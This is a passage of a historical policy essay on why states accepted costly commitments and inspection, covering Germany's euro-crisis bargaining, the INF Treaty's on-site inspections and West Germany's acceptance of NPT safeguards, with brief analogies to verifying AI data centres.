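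The defeat is their main argument against the view that Merkel had simply misjudged the crisis. They argue that if she had sincerely changed her mind, voters should have believed her because she was the toughest leader in the euro area. This is a little too simple, since voters can also punish a leader for a sudden reversal, although polls suggest that most Germans objected to the aid itself.

The officials Schoeller interviewed in Brussels and the German finance ministry ranked the motives differently. They said the government mainly feared that an early, cheap rescue would encourage other countries to borrow too much and leave Germany as the euro area's paymaster, and that the election was a secondary worry. Officials may well prefer to remember the more respectable motive, but the fear of becoming paymaster would explain why Germany kept resisting shared debt for years after the election.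 The two accounts are compatible, because fear of becoming paymaster and fear of losing votes both raise *c*, the cost of the obligation.

### What the delay cost

The Greek package grew from €45 billion on 11 April to €110 billion on 2 May, partly because the April offer covered only the first year of a planned three-year programme. Schneider and Slantchev attribute the increase to delay, and add that Germany's share alone came close to the whole sum that the EU had first planned to lend. This comparison overstates their case, but other evidence that delay did damage is stronger. The yield on Greek debt, which had passed 6% in March, reached 8.8% on ten-year bonds and more than 13% on two-year bonds by the end of April. The downgrades had spread to Portugal and Spain, and the euro area, which had been discussing loans to Greece alone, now needed a fund for all its members.

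This case is discouraging for leaders who wait for proof of danger. By the time Merkel had proof, the rescue cost more, and the panic that convinced her did not convince most of her voters. She lost the election as well. Schneider and Slantchev conclude that a German government less enthusiastic about the euro could have persuaded voters by the end of April that a bailout was necessary. Leaders whom voters already suspect of wanting to act are the most tempted to wait, because their warnings carry the least weight. A government that took some danger from AI seriously before its voters did could face the same problem.

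### The bargain of June 2012

By the summer of 2012 Italy and Spain were paying 6–7% to borrow, and Spain had asked for up to €100 billion to prop up its banks. The 2010 rescue fund and the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the permanent fund about to replace it, could at that time lend only to governments. As ESM's *Why is a direct bank recapitalisation instrument necessary?* explains, a government that passed the money on to its banks added the loan to its public debt. The extra debt made investors more nervous about the government's bonds, many of which the same banks held. Spain wanted the ESM to buy shares in the banks directly, but Germany had opposed this because the fund's members would then share the losses if the banks failed.

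EU leaders met in Brussels on 28 and 29 June, where they were due to approve a €120 billion pact for growth and jobs that mattered a great deal to the new French president, François Hollande. *The prospects of ambitious muddling through* (Emmanouilidis, 2012) describes how the Italian and Spanish prime ministers, Mario Monti and Mariano Rajoy, refused to sign it until they got help with their borrowing costs. Merkel was also short of time, because on the Friday afternoon she needed a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag for the ESM and a new treaty on budget discipline.

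The leaders of the euro countries reached a deal in the early hours of Friday. Merkel gave way on direct aid but insisted on a common bank supervisor first, according to *The ESMs direct banking recapitalisation*, by the German think tank cep. Under the cautious wording of the Council of the European Union's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012), the ESM "could" have the possibility of recapitalising banks directly, "following a regular decision", once an "effective single supervisory mechanism" involving the ECB existed. In practice, each such decision required a unanimous vote of the euro members, so Germany kept a veto over every payment.

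The condition made sense because each national supervisor has less reason to stop its own banks from taking risks if countries share the losses of failed banks. Germany would gain some control over how others ran their banks, which is part of *b*, the inducement. It would also have to let an outside supervisor examine its own banks, which is *s*, the exposure cost. Schoeller finds the same preference elsewhere in the crisis. Germany led the push for the budget treaty and linked ESM loans to its approval, but blocked proposals for common euro area debt. Many Germans still saw the June deal as a defeat for Merkel.

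### How Germany narrowed the promise

In September 2012 the ECB announced that it would buy unlimited amounts of the bonds of governments that had accepted an ESM programme. The announcement alone calmed investors and eased the pressure. Diessner and Genschel (2025), in *Monetary‐Fiscal Interactions and the Problem of Outdated Commitments*, write that Germany, Finland and the Netherlands then withdrew their support for direct bank aid by the end of the year. In the model's terms, *d* had fallen before they had to keep their promise. Monti and Rajoy had little left to bargain with, because they had lifted their veto on the growth pact on the night they won the pledge.

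On 25 September the three countries' finance ministers met near Helsinki and set out their reading of the June deal. The Finnish Ministry of Finance's *Joint Statement of the Ministers of Finance* (2012) makes national authorities responsible for "legacy assets", meaning bad loans from before the new supervisor took over. Private investors would pay first, then the bank's own government, and the ESM only as a last resort. In October Merkel ruled out moving Spain's existing loan off the government's books, saying "There will be no retroactive direct recapitalisation", as ForexLive reported. Schäuble, her finance minister, had just said that a country applying in future could still get help with old bad debts, which was hard to reconcile with the Helsinki statement.

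At the October 2012 summit, EU leaders dropped their plan to have the shared bank supervisor working by 1 January 2013 and aimed only to agree its legal framework by the end of 2012. The supervisor began work on 4 November 2014, and until then no bank could receive direct aid from the rescue fund.

The European Commission had proposed that the ECB supervise all of the euro area's roughly 6,000 banks. Germany wanted to keep its savings banks, most of which belong to towns and districts, under its own supervisors. In December 2012 finance ministers agreed that the ECB would directly supervise banks with more than €30 billion in assets, or with assets worth more than a fifth of their country's annual output. It would also supervise the three most important banks in each country and any bank that asked for or received direct aid from the rescue funds. Nearly all of Germany's more than 400 savings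 banks were below the size thresholds. The agreement therefore spared Germany much of the ECB supervision it had wanted to avoid, although Deutsche Bank and the large regional state banks came under the ECB, which can also take over the supervision of a smaller bank if it thinks this necessary.

In December 2014 the ESM announced the final rules for direct aid to banks. It could spend at most €60 billion, and only after private investors had taken losses and the funds for winding up failed banks had contributed. Its staff had already tested the scheme in two exercises based on real banks with altered data. *‘Just in case’*, a chapter of the ESM's own history, reports that in both cases the country would also have needed an ordinary rescue programme. The ESM would also have taken perhaps 70–80% of the bank's shares, so a government would probably have preferred to borrow the money and keep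 control.

No bank ever received direct aid from the ESM, partly because of Germany's conditions and partly because banks needed much less help by late 2014. An ECB review that autumn found that 25 of the 130 largest banks were short of capital, by €24.6 billion in total. Spain had needed the money in 2012, but it borrowed about €41 billion through its government instead. In 2018 the euro countries agreed to abolish direct aid once the ESM could lend to the common fund for winding up failed banks. The shared supervisor that Germany had demanded in return for allowing direct aid is still in place.

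## The Soviet Union accepts on-site inspection, 1986–1987

For four decades, Soviet leaders refused to give the United States access to their military sites, which were far more sensitive than the banks, Germany's largest, that officials in Frankfurt were allowed to examine. But on 8 December 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and opened 130 Soviet sites to on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors visit the places where a state keeps or breaks its commitment.

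### Four decades of refusal

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the first plan for inspection to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would license work on atomic energy, and its inspectors would look for violations. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch also wanted fixed penalties for offences such as owning a bomb illegally, which no state could escape by using its Security Council veto. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. According to a later summary in the magazine Time, it also objected that inspection was incompatible with national security.

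Soviet leaders worried about appearing to oppose verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's cables, describes how a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet delegation seemed to reject it altogether. The next month Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

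Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for him at the UN, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In the model, the cost of the obligation (*c*) was so high that the terms of inspection hardly mattered.

They mattered more in the talks on banning nuclear tests, which began in 1958. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on instruments, so Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records the haggling over the number of visits. The United States had suggested 20 a year, and in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and said that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets were again talking about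 two or three.

President Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he did not fully understand why inspection caused such difficulty. With only four or five visits a year still in dispute, the two sides gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty they signed that summer banned other kinds of nuclear test, according to ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections.

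Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote in a July 1962 cable, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, and that he probably cared even more about hiding "his relative weakness".

The exposure cost (*s*) is higher for closed societies because inspectors learn more there. A Soviet analyst could read about American forces in newspapers, published budgets and records of congressional hearings, so a visit would have added fairly little. The Soviet government published almost nothing comparable. Secrecy was also a form of defence, because an enemy cannot plan to destroy missiles he cannot locate, and he may be more cautious than necessary if he does not know how few there are. Inspection therefore threatened a real loss, even though the Soviet complaint about spies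 was also propaganda.

### The answer changes, 1985–1987

When Gorbachev took power in March 1985, the main quarrel was over missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach almost all of Western Europe. In late 1983 NATO responded by starting to deploy American cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. Gorbachev described the Pershings, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes, as "a gun pressed to our temple".

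In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the plan to the Soviet General Staff and its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. Its drafters thought that the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and that if they accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than its drafters did.

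On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The government announced nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the fallout, and Gorbachev did not speak about it on television until 14 May. In August Soviet scientists gave an unusually frank account of the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, and in September the Soviet Union signed a convention that obliges states to report such accidents quickly. Gorbachev wrote twenty years later that Chernobyl had made it much easier to imagine what a nuclear bomb would do.

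Chernobyl's effect on the decision to accept inspection is hard to establish. The abolition plan came three months before the accident, so Chernobyl did not start the change in nuclear policy, and Savranskaya and Blanton explain the road to the INF Treaty without mentioning it. But the first Soviet concession on inspection came within five months of the accident, which secrecy had made worse. The accident plausibly weakened officials who defended secrecy out of habit.

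The Soviet Union conceded on-site inspection in the Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement among 35 states about military exercises in Europe. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history, explains that a host had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with more than 17,000 troops. Other states could send four officers to inspect it, and the host had no right to refuse. But each state could inspect only once a year outside its own alliance, and in 1987 there were only five such inspections.

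At the Reykjavik summit that October, the Soviet side agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification of missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's treaty history. Gorbachev and Reagan also agreed to keep only 100 warheads each on intermediate-range missiles, with none in Europe. Gorbachev would sign this only as part of a package that limited Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, and the summit failed.

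On 26 February 1987 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed to negotiate intermediate-range missiles separately from other arms issues. In late March the Soviet side accepted inspection "anytime, anywhere". In April Gorbachev told US Secretary of State George Shultz that he would include shorter-range missiles too, and he offered more verification than the Americans were ready for, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). In July he agreed to eliminate both classes of missile worldwide.

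### Washington withdraws its own demand

American conservatives had long insisted on the strictest possible inspection, and some hard-liners hoped this demand would lead Moscow to reject a treaty. The American position included "challenge" inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the idea because they feared the Soviets might agree. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". In August 1987 American negotiators proposed limiting challenge inspections to a few facilities. The White House argued that a worldwide ban would leave no missile factories or launch sites to inspect.

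Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, gives a less tidy account in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016). His team kept thinking of ways the Soviets could cheat and tightening its proposals, until it noticed that every new right would apply to both sides. A White House official called this the "Fruit Loops problem", because Soviet inspectors could have demanded entry to a Kellogg's cereal factory. Glitman also believed that the Soviets made some of their most open offers for propaganda and would not have carried them out. This was never tested, because the Americans first withdrew their demand for the most intrusive inspections.

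The retreat shows that open societies also risk exposing secrets when they accept inspection. Much of what the United States wanted to hide was in private contractors' plants, and similar fears about industrial secrets had dominated West Germany's talks on nuclear safeguards twenty years earlier. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director later acknowledged that, under the compromise, the treaty could not guarantee that no Soviet missile remained hidden. Only inspection anytime and anywhere, with no possibility of refusal, could have provided more assurance.

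Negotiations on a global ban on chemical weapons took a similar course. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections with no right of refusal. In August 1987 Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered very strict inspection of chemical weapons sites. By 1991 the Americans were asking for ways to keep inspectors out of sensitive places. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets the inspected state limit what visitors see under "managed access" rules. In 1998 the US Congress went further and authorised the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

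### How the inspections worked

Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment as of 1 November 1987, with their locations, photographs and site diagrams. It had to update the figures every six months. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes five ways inspectors checked the lists and what happened to the listed missiles.

| Inspection | Period | What inspectors did |
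|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July–August 1988 | Counted the missiles and equipment at 130 Soviet and 31 American sites |
| Elimination | 1988–1991 | Watched the other side crush, burn, blow up or launch its missiles |
| Close-out | 1988–1991 | Confirmed that closed sites no longer held banned items |
| Short-notice | 1988–2001 | Made up to 20 visits a year for three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five |
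| Portal monitoring | From July 1988 | Watched the gates of one missile plant on each side around the clock |

For a short-notice visit, a team of up to ten inspectors gave at least 16 hours' warning of its arrival, but named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to bring the inspectors there. They then had 24 hours to search buildings, vehicles and containers big enough to hide a banned item.

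Other rules limited the host's exposure. Inspectors could visit only the sites on the lists. The host's officers examined their equipment, escorted them everywhere and took all the photographs. Inspectors recorded what they found, but only their governments could decide whether it broke the treaty.

Portal monitoring went furthest in combining access with secrecy. Workers at Votkinsk, in Russia, had assembled SS-20s and were still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The second stages of the two missiles differed in length by only a few centimetres. Up to 30 American inspectors watched the plant from outside but could not enter. They could measure any outgoing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray its load and look inside eight missile canisters a year. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing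 II rocket motors.

Glitman recalls that negotiators wrote the X-ray machine into the treaty before anyone had built one. This is a hopeful precedent for monitoring data centres with devices that do not exist yet. The machine caused the worst dispute of the inspections. In March 1989 Soviet officials refused to let the Americans scan three railway wagons at Votkinsk, saying the two sides had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. The US Secretary of State complained, and experts from both countries settled the dispute after five days of meetings at the plant.

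By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The two countries had carried out more than 630 inspections.

### Why Moscow agreed

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic pressure explains the Soviet retreat from confrontation better than new ideas do. Production was becoming more international, and the Soviet Union was largely shut out of this change. In their view, the new ideas in Moscow were a response to decline. This would make the cost of no agreement (*d*) the main cause of the retreat, since every further year of the arms race weakened the country.

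The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, but the concessions on inspection came only in 1986. To explain the delay, Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Soviet leaders began to "agonize over relative decline" only in the early 1980s, once it had become undeniable, as Trachtenberg recounts in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*. That leaves a gap of a few years, and two ailing leaders held office for most of it, so the lack of change before Gorbachev is weak evidence against the economic explanation.

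English replies in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth neglect the "new thinkers", the reformers whose ideas Gorbachev brought into government. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives much of the credit to scientists and doctors who worked with colleagues across the Cold War divide. In the summer of 1986, for example, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake monitors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American scientists could then gather data in the kind of place Khrushchev had kept inspectors away from.

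Savranskaya and Blanton find that Soviet physicists had a similar influence on missile defence policy. Evgeny Velikhov, Roald Sagdeev and others thought Reagan's shield would not work, and their view helped persuade Gorbachev to stop making limits on it a condition of every other agreement.

The military balance partly supports both explanations. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but the treaty eliminated the American Pershings, which is why many Soviet officers supported it. The missiles the Soviet Union gave up were also less useful than their number suggests. Soviet doctrine called for advances of 150 km a day in a European war, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that troops could not manage even 50 km a day across a nuclear battlefield and that most would die of radiation poisoning.

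The Soviet records support parts of each account. Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that reviving the country meant freeing it from the burden of the arms race, as Brooks and Wohlforth would expect. He also thought Gorbachev had recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". A shrinking economy does not explain that belief, which was the opposite of Khrushchev's. A leader who expects no attack has much less to lose if foreigners learn where his missiles are.

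The arguments that persuaded the Politburo in February 1987 were mostly about politics. In a memorandum the day before the meeting, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev noted that Reagan had less than two years left in office and had been weakened by a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. He argued that only a major new offer could produce a treaty in time. Shevardnadze added that the Soviet Union needed to win back European opinion after resuming nuclear tests. The economic explanation could still be right, because people who have lived with a problem for years may not bother to mention it.

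Senior military figures opposed the terms, and a different leader could have refused them in the same economic conditions. In April Gorbachev and Shevardnadze agreed to scrap the Oka, a new missile that the Soviets had tested only to 400 km, below the range the treaty covered. They kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting with Shultz because he opposed the concession. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". In May an amateur West German pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with a more loyal minister.

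However, the quarrel was over the Oka, and Savranskaya and Blanton describe no comparable fight over letting inspectors in. The military had not given up secrecy either. In October 1987, officials prepared a paper for a meeting at which Akhromeyev presented the subject. They put the Oka's true range at up to 600 km and advised against telling the Americans.

Economic decline and the Pershing missiles best explain why Soviet leaders wanted an agreement, while Gorbachev's beliefs and appointments better explain its unequal terms and the sudden openness to inspection. In the model, economic decline and the missiles raised *d*, and Gorbachev's beliefs lowered *s*. Historians still cannot see the General Staff's archives, and evidence there of the military's private view of inspection may change this judgement.

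### The end of the treaty

The treaty had no expiry date, but it limited inspections to 13 years. According to Glitman, negotiators chose that period because experts thought any hidden missiles would be obsolete by then. Inspections ended in May 2001, more than nine years after the Soviet Union had broken up, and both sides then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

By 2013 the United States and Russia were accusing each other of violating the treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Richter points out that the two governments no longer had jointly gathered data to settle such disputes. The United States formally left on 2 August 2019, citing a banned Russian missile, and Russia ended its participation the same day.

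The treaty lasted 31 years, much longer than the pressures that had produced it. The Pershings and the Soviet Union were both gone by 1991. The old missiles stayed destroyed without further effort, but the ban on new ones depended on both sides continuing to prefer a world without them. By the 2010s Russia had built a banned missile, and American planners were worried about China, which had many such missiles and had never joined the treaty. Either side could leave with only six months' notice, and the main penalty was that the other could then build the missiles too.

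Extending the inspections would have been easier in 2001, when relations were better. After the accusations began, Washington and Moscow could not agree on how to resume inspections.

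## West Germany accepts nuclear safeguards

West Germany worried that inspectors would expose its industrial secrets, as American negotiators did twenty years later and as AI companies would if inspectors entered their data centres. It had one of the world's most advanced civilian nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, required states without nuclear weapons to promise never to acquire them and to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material to bombs. West Germany signed in November 1969 and ratified in 1975, after years of work to limit what inspectors could see.

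### What Bonn objected to

American and Soviet negotiators settled the treaty's first two articles before Washington consulted its allies, and Bonn received the text on 16 December 1966. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) that by February American diplomats thought "raging" was not too strong a word for the German debate. His paper sorts the complaints by type.

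Several members of parliament and scientists feared that IAEA inspectors from communist countries would use their visits for industrial espionage. One defence expert added that Moscow could hinder West German research by claiming that civilian projects were a cover for weapons work.

The treaty's duties were also unequal. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it requires no inspection of that state's civilian plants. West German firms would therefore have to admit inspectors when their American competitors did not. Many West German politicians objected even more to the loss of rank, because the treaty would permanently keep their country below Britain and France. Finance minister Franz Josef Strauß, who led the Bavarian conservatives, told Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger that the treaty would "degrade Germany to the divided object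 of a super-cartel of the world powers" (Strauß (1967), in *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*).

West Germany would also lose a bargaining chip. In the State Department briefing *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, Malin (1967) traces all the German difficulties to an "unspoken" reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons permanently without progress on reunification, which the Soviet Union opposed. Hughes also doubted that espionage was the main issue, although he noted that no critic wanted to start building a bomb.

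Both Americans were guessing at the Germans' unstated motives, and the German concern about industrial secrecy was more than a pretext. A cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs describes one German official contradicting the disarmament commissioner, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, who had called the espionage worry a dead issue. West Germany also kept bargaining over inspection for more than three years after it signed, which it had little reason to do if the complaint was only an excuse for refusing.

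The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on building nuclear weapons changed less for West Germany than the uproar suggested, because the country had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make them on its territory. The treaty would extend that promise to acquiring or controlling nuclear weapons anywhere, and West Germany would owe it to every member, including the Soviet Union.

### Reasons to sign anyway

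Governments rarely write down their estimate of *d*, the cost of no agreement, but Bonn's officials did. After Soviet troops crushed Czechoslovakia's reform movement in August 1968, Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office what would happen if West Germany did not sign. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* summarises the replies. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, expected "a severe stress test" if the treaty failed for lack of a German signature, but thought the country could get through it. Schnippenkötter called the negative consequences "objectively low". Both men opposed the treaty, and the official who drafted another assessment could find no "common denominator" with the ambassadors' views. Even officials with access to the files based their estimates of *d* largely on what they already thought of the treaty.

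West Germany's reliance on American troops and nuclear weapons was the most basic pressure on it, but historians disagree about whether Washington used that reliance to get the signature. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that security guarantees alone may not stop an ally from seeking the bomb, and that the patron may also have to threaten to abandon it. An important piece of his evidence is a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament. Rostow warned that a West Germany with its own nuclear weapons would tear the alliance apart and might be destroyed. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the argument convincing but asks why Bonn had not foreseen such pressure.

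The conversation is weaker evidence about West Germany's decision on the treaty than about its decision on the bomb. West Germany had already decided not to build its own weapons, Barzel seems to have left the warning out of his report to Kiesinger, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty. West Germany signed it when Nixon was president, and his officials pressed much less hard. Earlier hints of troop withdrawals had also failed to make West Germany keep up with the arms purchases it had promised in return for the American presence.

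Dependence on the alliance still limited how long Bonn could hold out. Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser, wrote in 1968 that the country could not risk straining relations with its protector, and Kiesinger conceded the next year that it would eventually have to sign. Shortly before signing, Bonn prepared talking points, included in the State Department's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*, that made NATO's continued existence an assumption behind German membership of the treaty.

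There is little evidence that the United States threatened to cut off West Germany's nuclear fuel. West Germany relied on imported enriched uranium, and Strauß wrote that the United States was "allegedly" threatening to withdraw it, but he was repeating a rumour and was the treaty's fiercest opponent. The treaty itself was a greater danger to supplies, since it forbids members to provide nuclear material to non-nuclear states without the required safeguards. The government acknowledged in a memorandum, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), that this clause would have blocked further deliveries if the treaty had not allowed time to negotiate safeguards. It had therefore asked the United States in 1969 to keep supplying Euratom, the European atomic agency, even if those negotiations ran late.

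The wish for détente, or better relations with the East, is the best-supported explanation because it accounts for the timing. In July 1968 Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, wrote to Kiesinger that the "credibility of our détente policy" depended on the treaty, and urged him to sign by early autumn. Governments in the Soviet bloc treated a signature as a test of West German intentions. The invasion of Czechoslovakia set Brandt back. The Australian embassy in Bonn reported that opposition had grown among Kiesinger's Christian Democrats and that even Brandt's Social Democrats had lost their enthusiasm for signing early. Strauß was ready to break with Kiesinger's party over the treaty, so Kiesinger put off the decision. After the election of 28 September 1969, Brandt formed a government that excluded both Kiesinger's and Strauß's parties, and it signed the treaty on 28 November.

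Outside pressure had changed little in the meantime, but Brandt saw signing as a step towards the agreements he wanted with Moscow and Warsaw, while Strauß saw it as a surrender of sovereignty. Kiesinger also expected to sign eventually, so the election probably affected when West Germany signed more than whether it did.

### Inspection without free access

An early American draft would have required non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. By April 1967 the text had changed, mostly at German request. According to Malin's paper, the revised draft applied safeguards to nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, and required them to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. It also added a paragraph to the preamble that supported checking the flow of material with instruments at "certain strategic points". In *Bonn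 und die Bombe*, Küntzel (2014) connects this principle with a "Karlsruhe doctrine", named after the city where West Germany had a large nuclear research centre.

The IAEA's existing safeguards covered only particular plants or shipments, usually because a supplier had insisted on them. The treaty applied to all the peaceful nuclear material in a country, so the agency needed a new system, as it explained in 1971. The model agreement it published that year addresses the German complaints about secrecy almost one by one.

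| Worry | Rule in the model agreement |
|---|---|
| Inspectors will wander through a plant | On routine visits they may see only the agreed strategic points and the plant's records |
| An inspector may be a spy | The state can object to any inspector and can send escorts |
| Design documents will leak | Inspectors can study sensitive designs on the state's premises, without taking them away |
| A rival will learn a secret process | The state can ask for a special accounting area around that step |
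| Visits will disrupt production | Each type of plant has a yearly limit on inspection |

A strategic point is a place where inspectors can measure material or watch over it, and the points together must give them all the information they need. A reactor gets at most 50 inspector-days a year. A plant that handles plutonium gets at most 30 × √E, where E is the number of kilograms it holds or the number it processes in a year, whichever is greater, and this limit never falls below 450 days. The limit is 600 days for 400 kg and 1,200 days for 1,600 kg, so four times the plutonium only doubles the limit.

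*International Safeguards*, a set of MIT course notes, calls the agreement a compromise and points out that the states in favour of intrusive checks were largely those that would not have to undergo them, such as the United States and the Soviet Union.

Euratom already sent its own inspectors to plants in the European Community, and Bonn wanted the IAEA to verify their work instead of repeating it. An American draft from early April 1967 would have applied IAEA safeguards automatically if the two agencies had not agreed within three years, so the IAEA could have waited for the deadline. On 19 April West Germany proposed replacing this clause, and the United States accepted the next day. In January 1968 the American delegate in Geneva set out principles under which states could negotiate jointly and the IAEA should use existing safeguards, as long as it could satisfy itself that nobody was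 diverting material.

The United States and Britain also offered to put their own plants under the same checks. On 2 December 1967 Johnson promised that, once the treaty's safeguards applied, the IAEA could inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those of direct importance to national security. Britain made a similar promise. These inspections would put American and British companies under the same burden as their German competitors, though they would do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because both countries already had them. Bonn attached "vital importance" to the American promise in its 1969 talking points. The treaty contains neither offer, so West Germany had to trust both governments to keep their word.

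### How material accounting works

Inspectors can respect these limits because they check quantities instead of watching the work. Staff divide a plant into areas and record how much nuclear material enters and leaves each one. At intervals they measure what is there and compare it with the records. Here is a year's account for an invented workshop that makes fuel from plutonium:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
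|---|---|
| Measured stock on 1 January | 100.0 |
| Received during the year | + 60.0 |
| Shipped out as fuel | − 55.0 |
| Measured waste | − 1.0 |
| **Book inventory on 31 December** | **104.0** |
| Measured stock on 31 December | 103.2 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **0.8** |

The missing 0.8 kg does not prove theft, because some plutonium sticks to equipment and every measurement has an error. The gap is unremarkable if the combined error could be as large as 1 kg, but inspectors need an explanation if the error could be only 0.3 kg. The IAEA therefore reports the missing amount together with the limits of accuracy for that figure.

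A dishonest operator could falsify the records, so inspectors also take their own measurements and samples. They compare what one plant reports shipping with what the next reports receiving, and they use seals and surveillance equipment to detect movements of material between visits. They learn how much plutonium went into a process and how much came out without needing to know how the process works.

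The method becomes less reliable as plants grow. A 1% error on 60 kg is 0.6 kg, but on 6,000 kg a year it is 60 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

### What the delay bought

On 31 July 1968 the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed not to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until Euratom and the IAEA had reached a satisfactory agreement. West Germany repeated this condition when it signed the treaty. IALANA, a lawyers' association opposed to nuclear weapons, published the text in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). The two agencies and seven governments signed their agreement on 5 April 1973. The lower house of the West German parliament approved the treaty on 20 February 1974, and the upper house followed on 8 March after rejecting a motion by Bavaria to reopen the matter. West Germany ratified the treaty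 in 1975, the year of the first conference to review it. *Aufzeichnung von Roth* (1974), a German Foreign Office paper, points out that only members could attend.

Bonn had won most of its changes before it signed. Besides the strategic points and the clause on Euratom, it had obtained six American interpretations of the treaty. These allowed the United States to keep nuclear weapons in West Germany and NATO members to plan their use together, and they left room for a future European federation to inherit British or French weapons. The Soviet Union received the interpretations without comment, but Bonn had wanted binding acceptance. Bonn's main gain from further delay after signing was the agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. Italy, Japan and Switzerland had also been in dispute with the nuclear powers, so it is hard to say how many of the improvements were due to Bonn alone.

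West Germany was also concerned about the treaty's duration. The American draft of April 1967 had no time limit, and in January 1968 Kiesinger was still complaining of the treaty's "inflexibility", although he called the new article on safeguards progress, according to the US Embassy Bonn's *FRG Defense Council Meeting on NPT* (1968). The final text required members to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. By the time of that decision, Germany and the other Western states wanted it to continue without limit. Krause (1995) thinks the negotiators would have been much more careful with the 25-year clause if they had known in 1967 how times would change.

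Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but any of them can still leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Payne (2026) writes in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington* that West Germany's signature had only "seemingly" settled the question of an independent German nuclear force.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Material accounting can detect theft from declared stocks of nuclear material but cannot find undeclared ones. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme.

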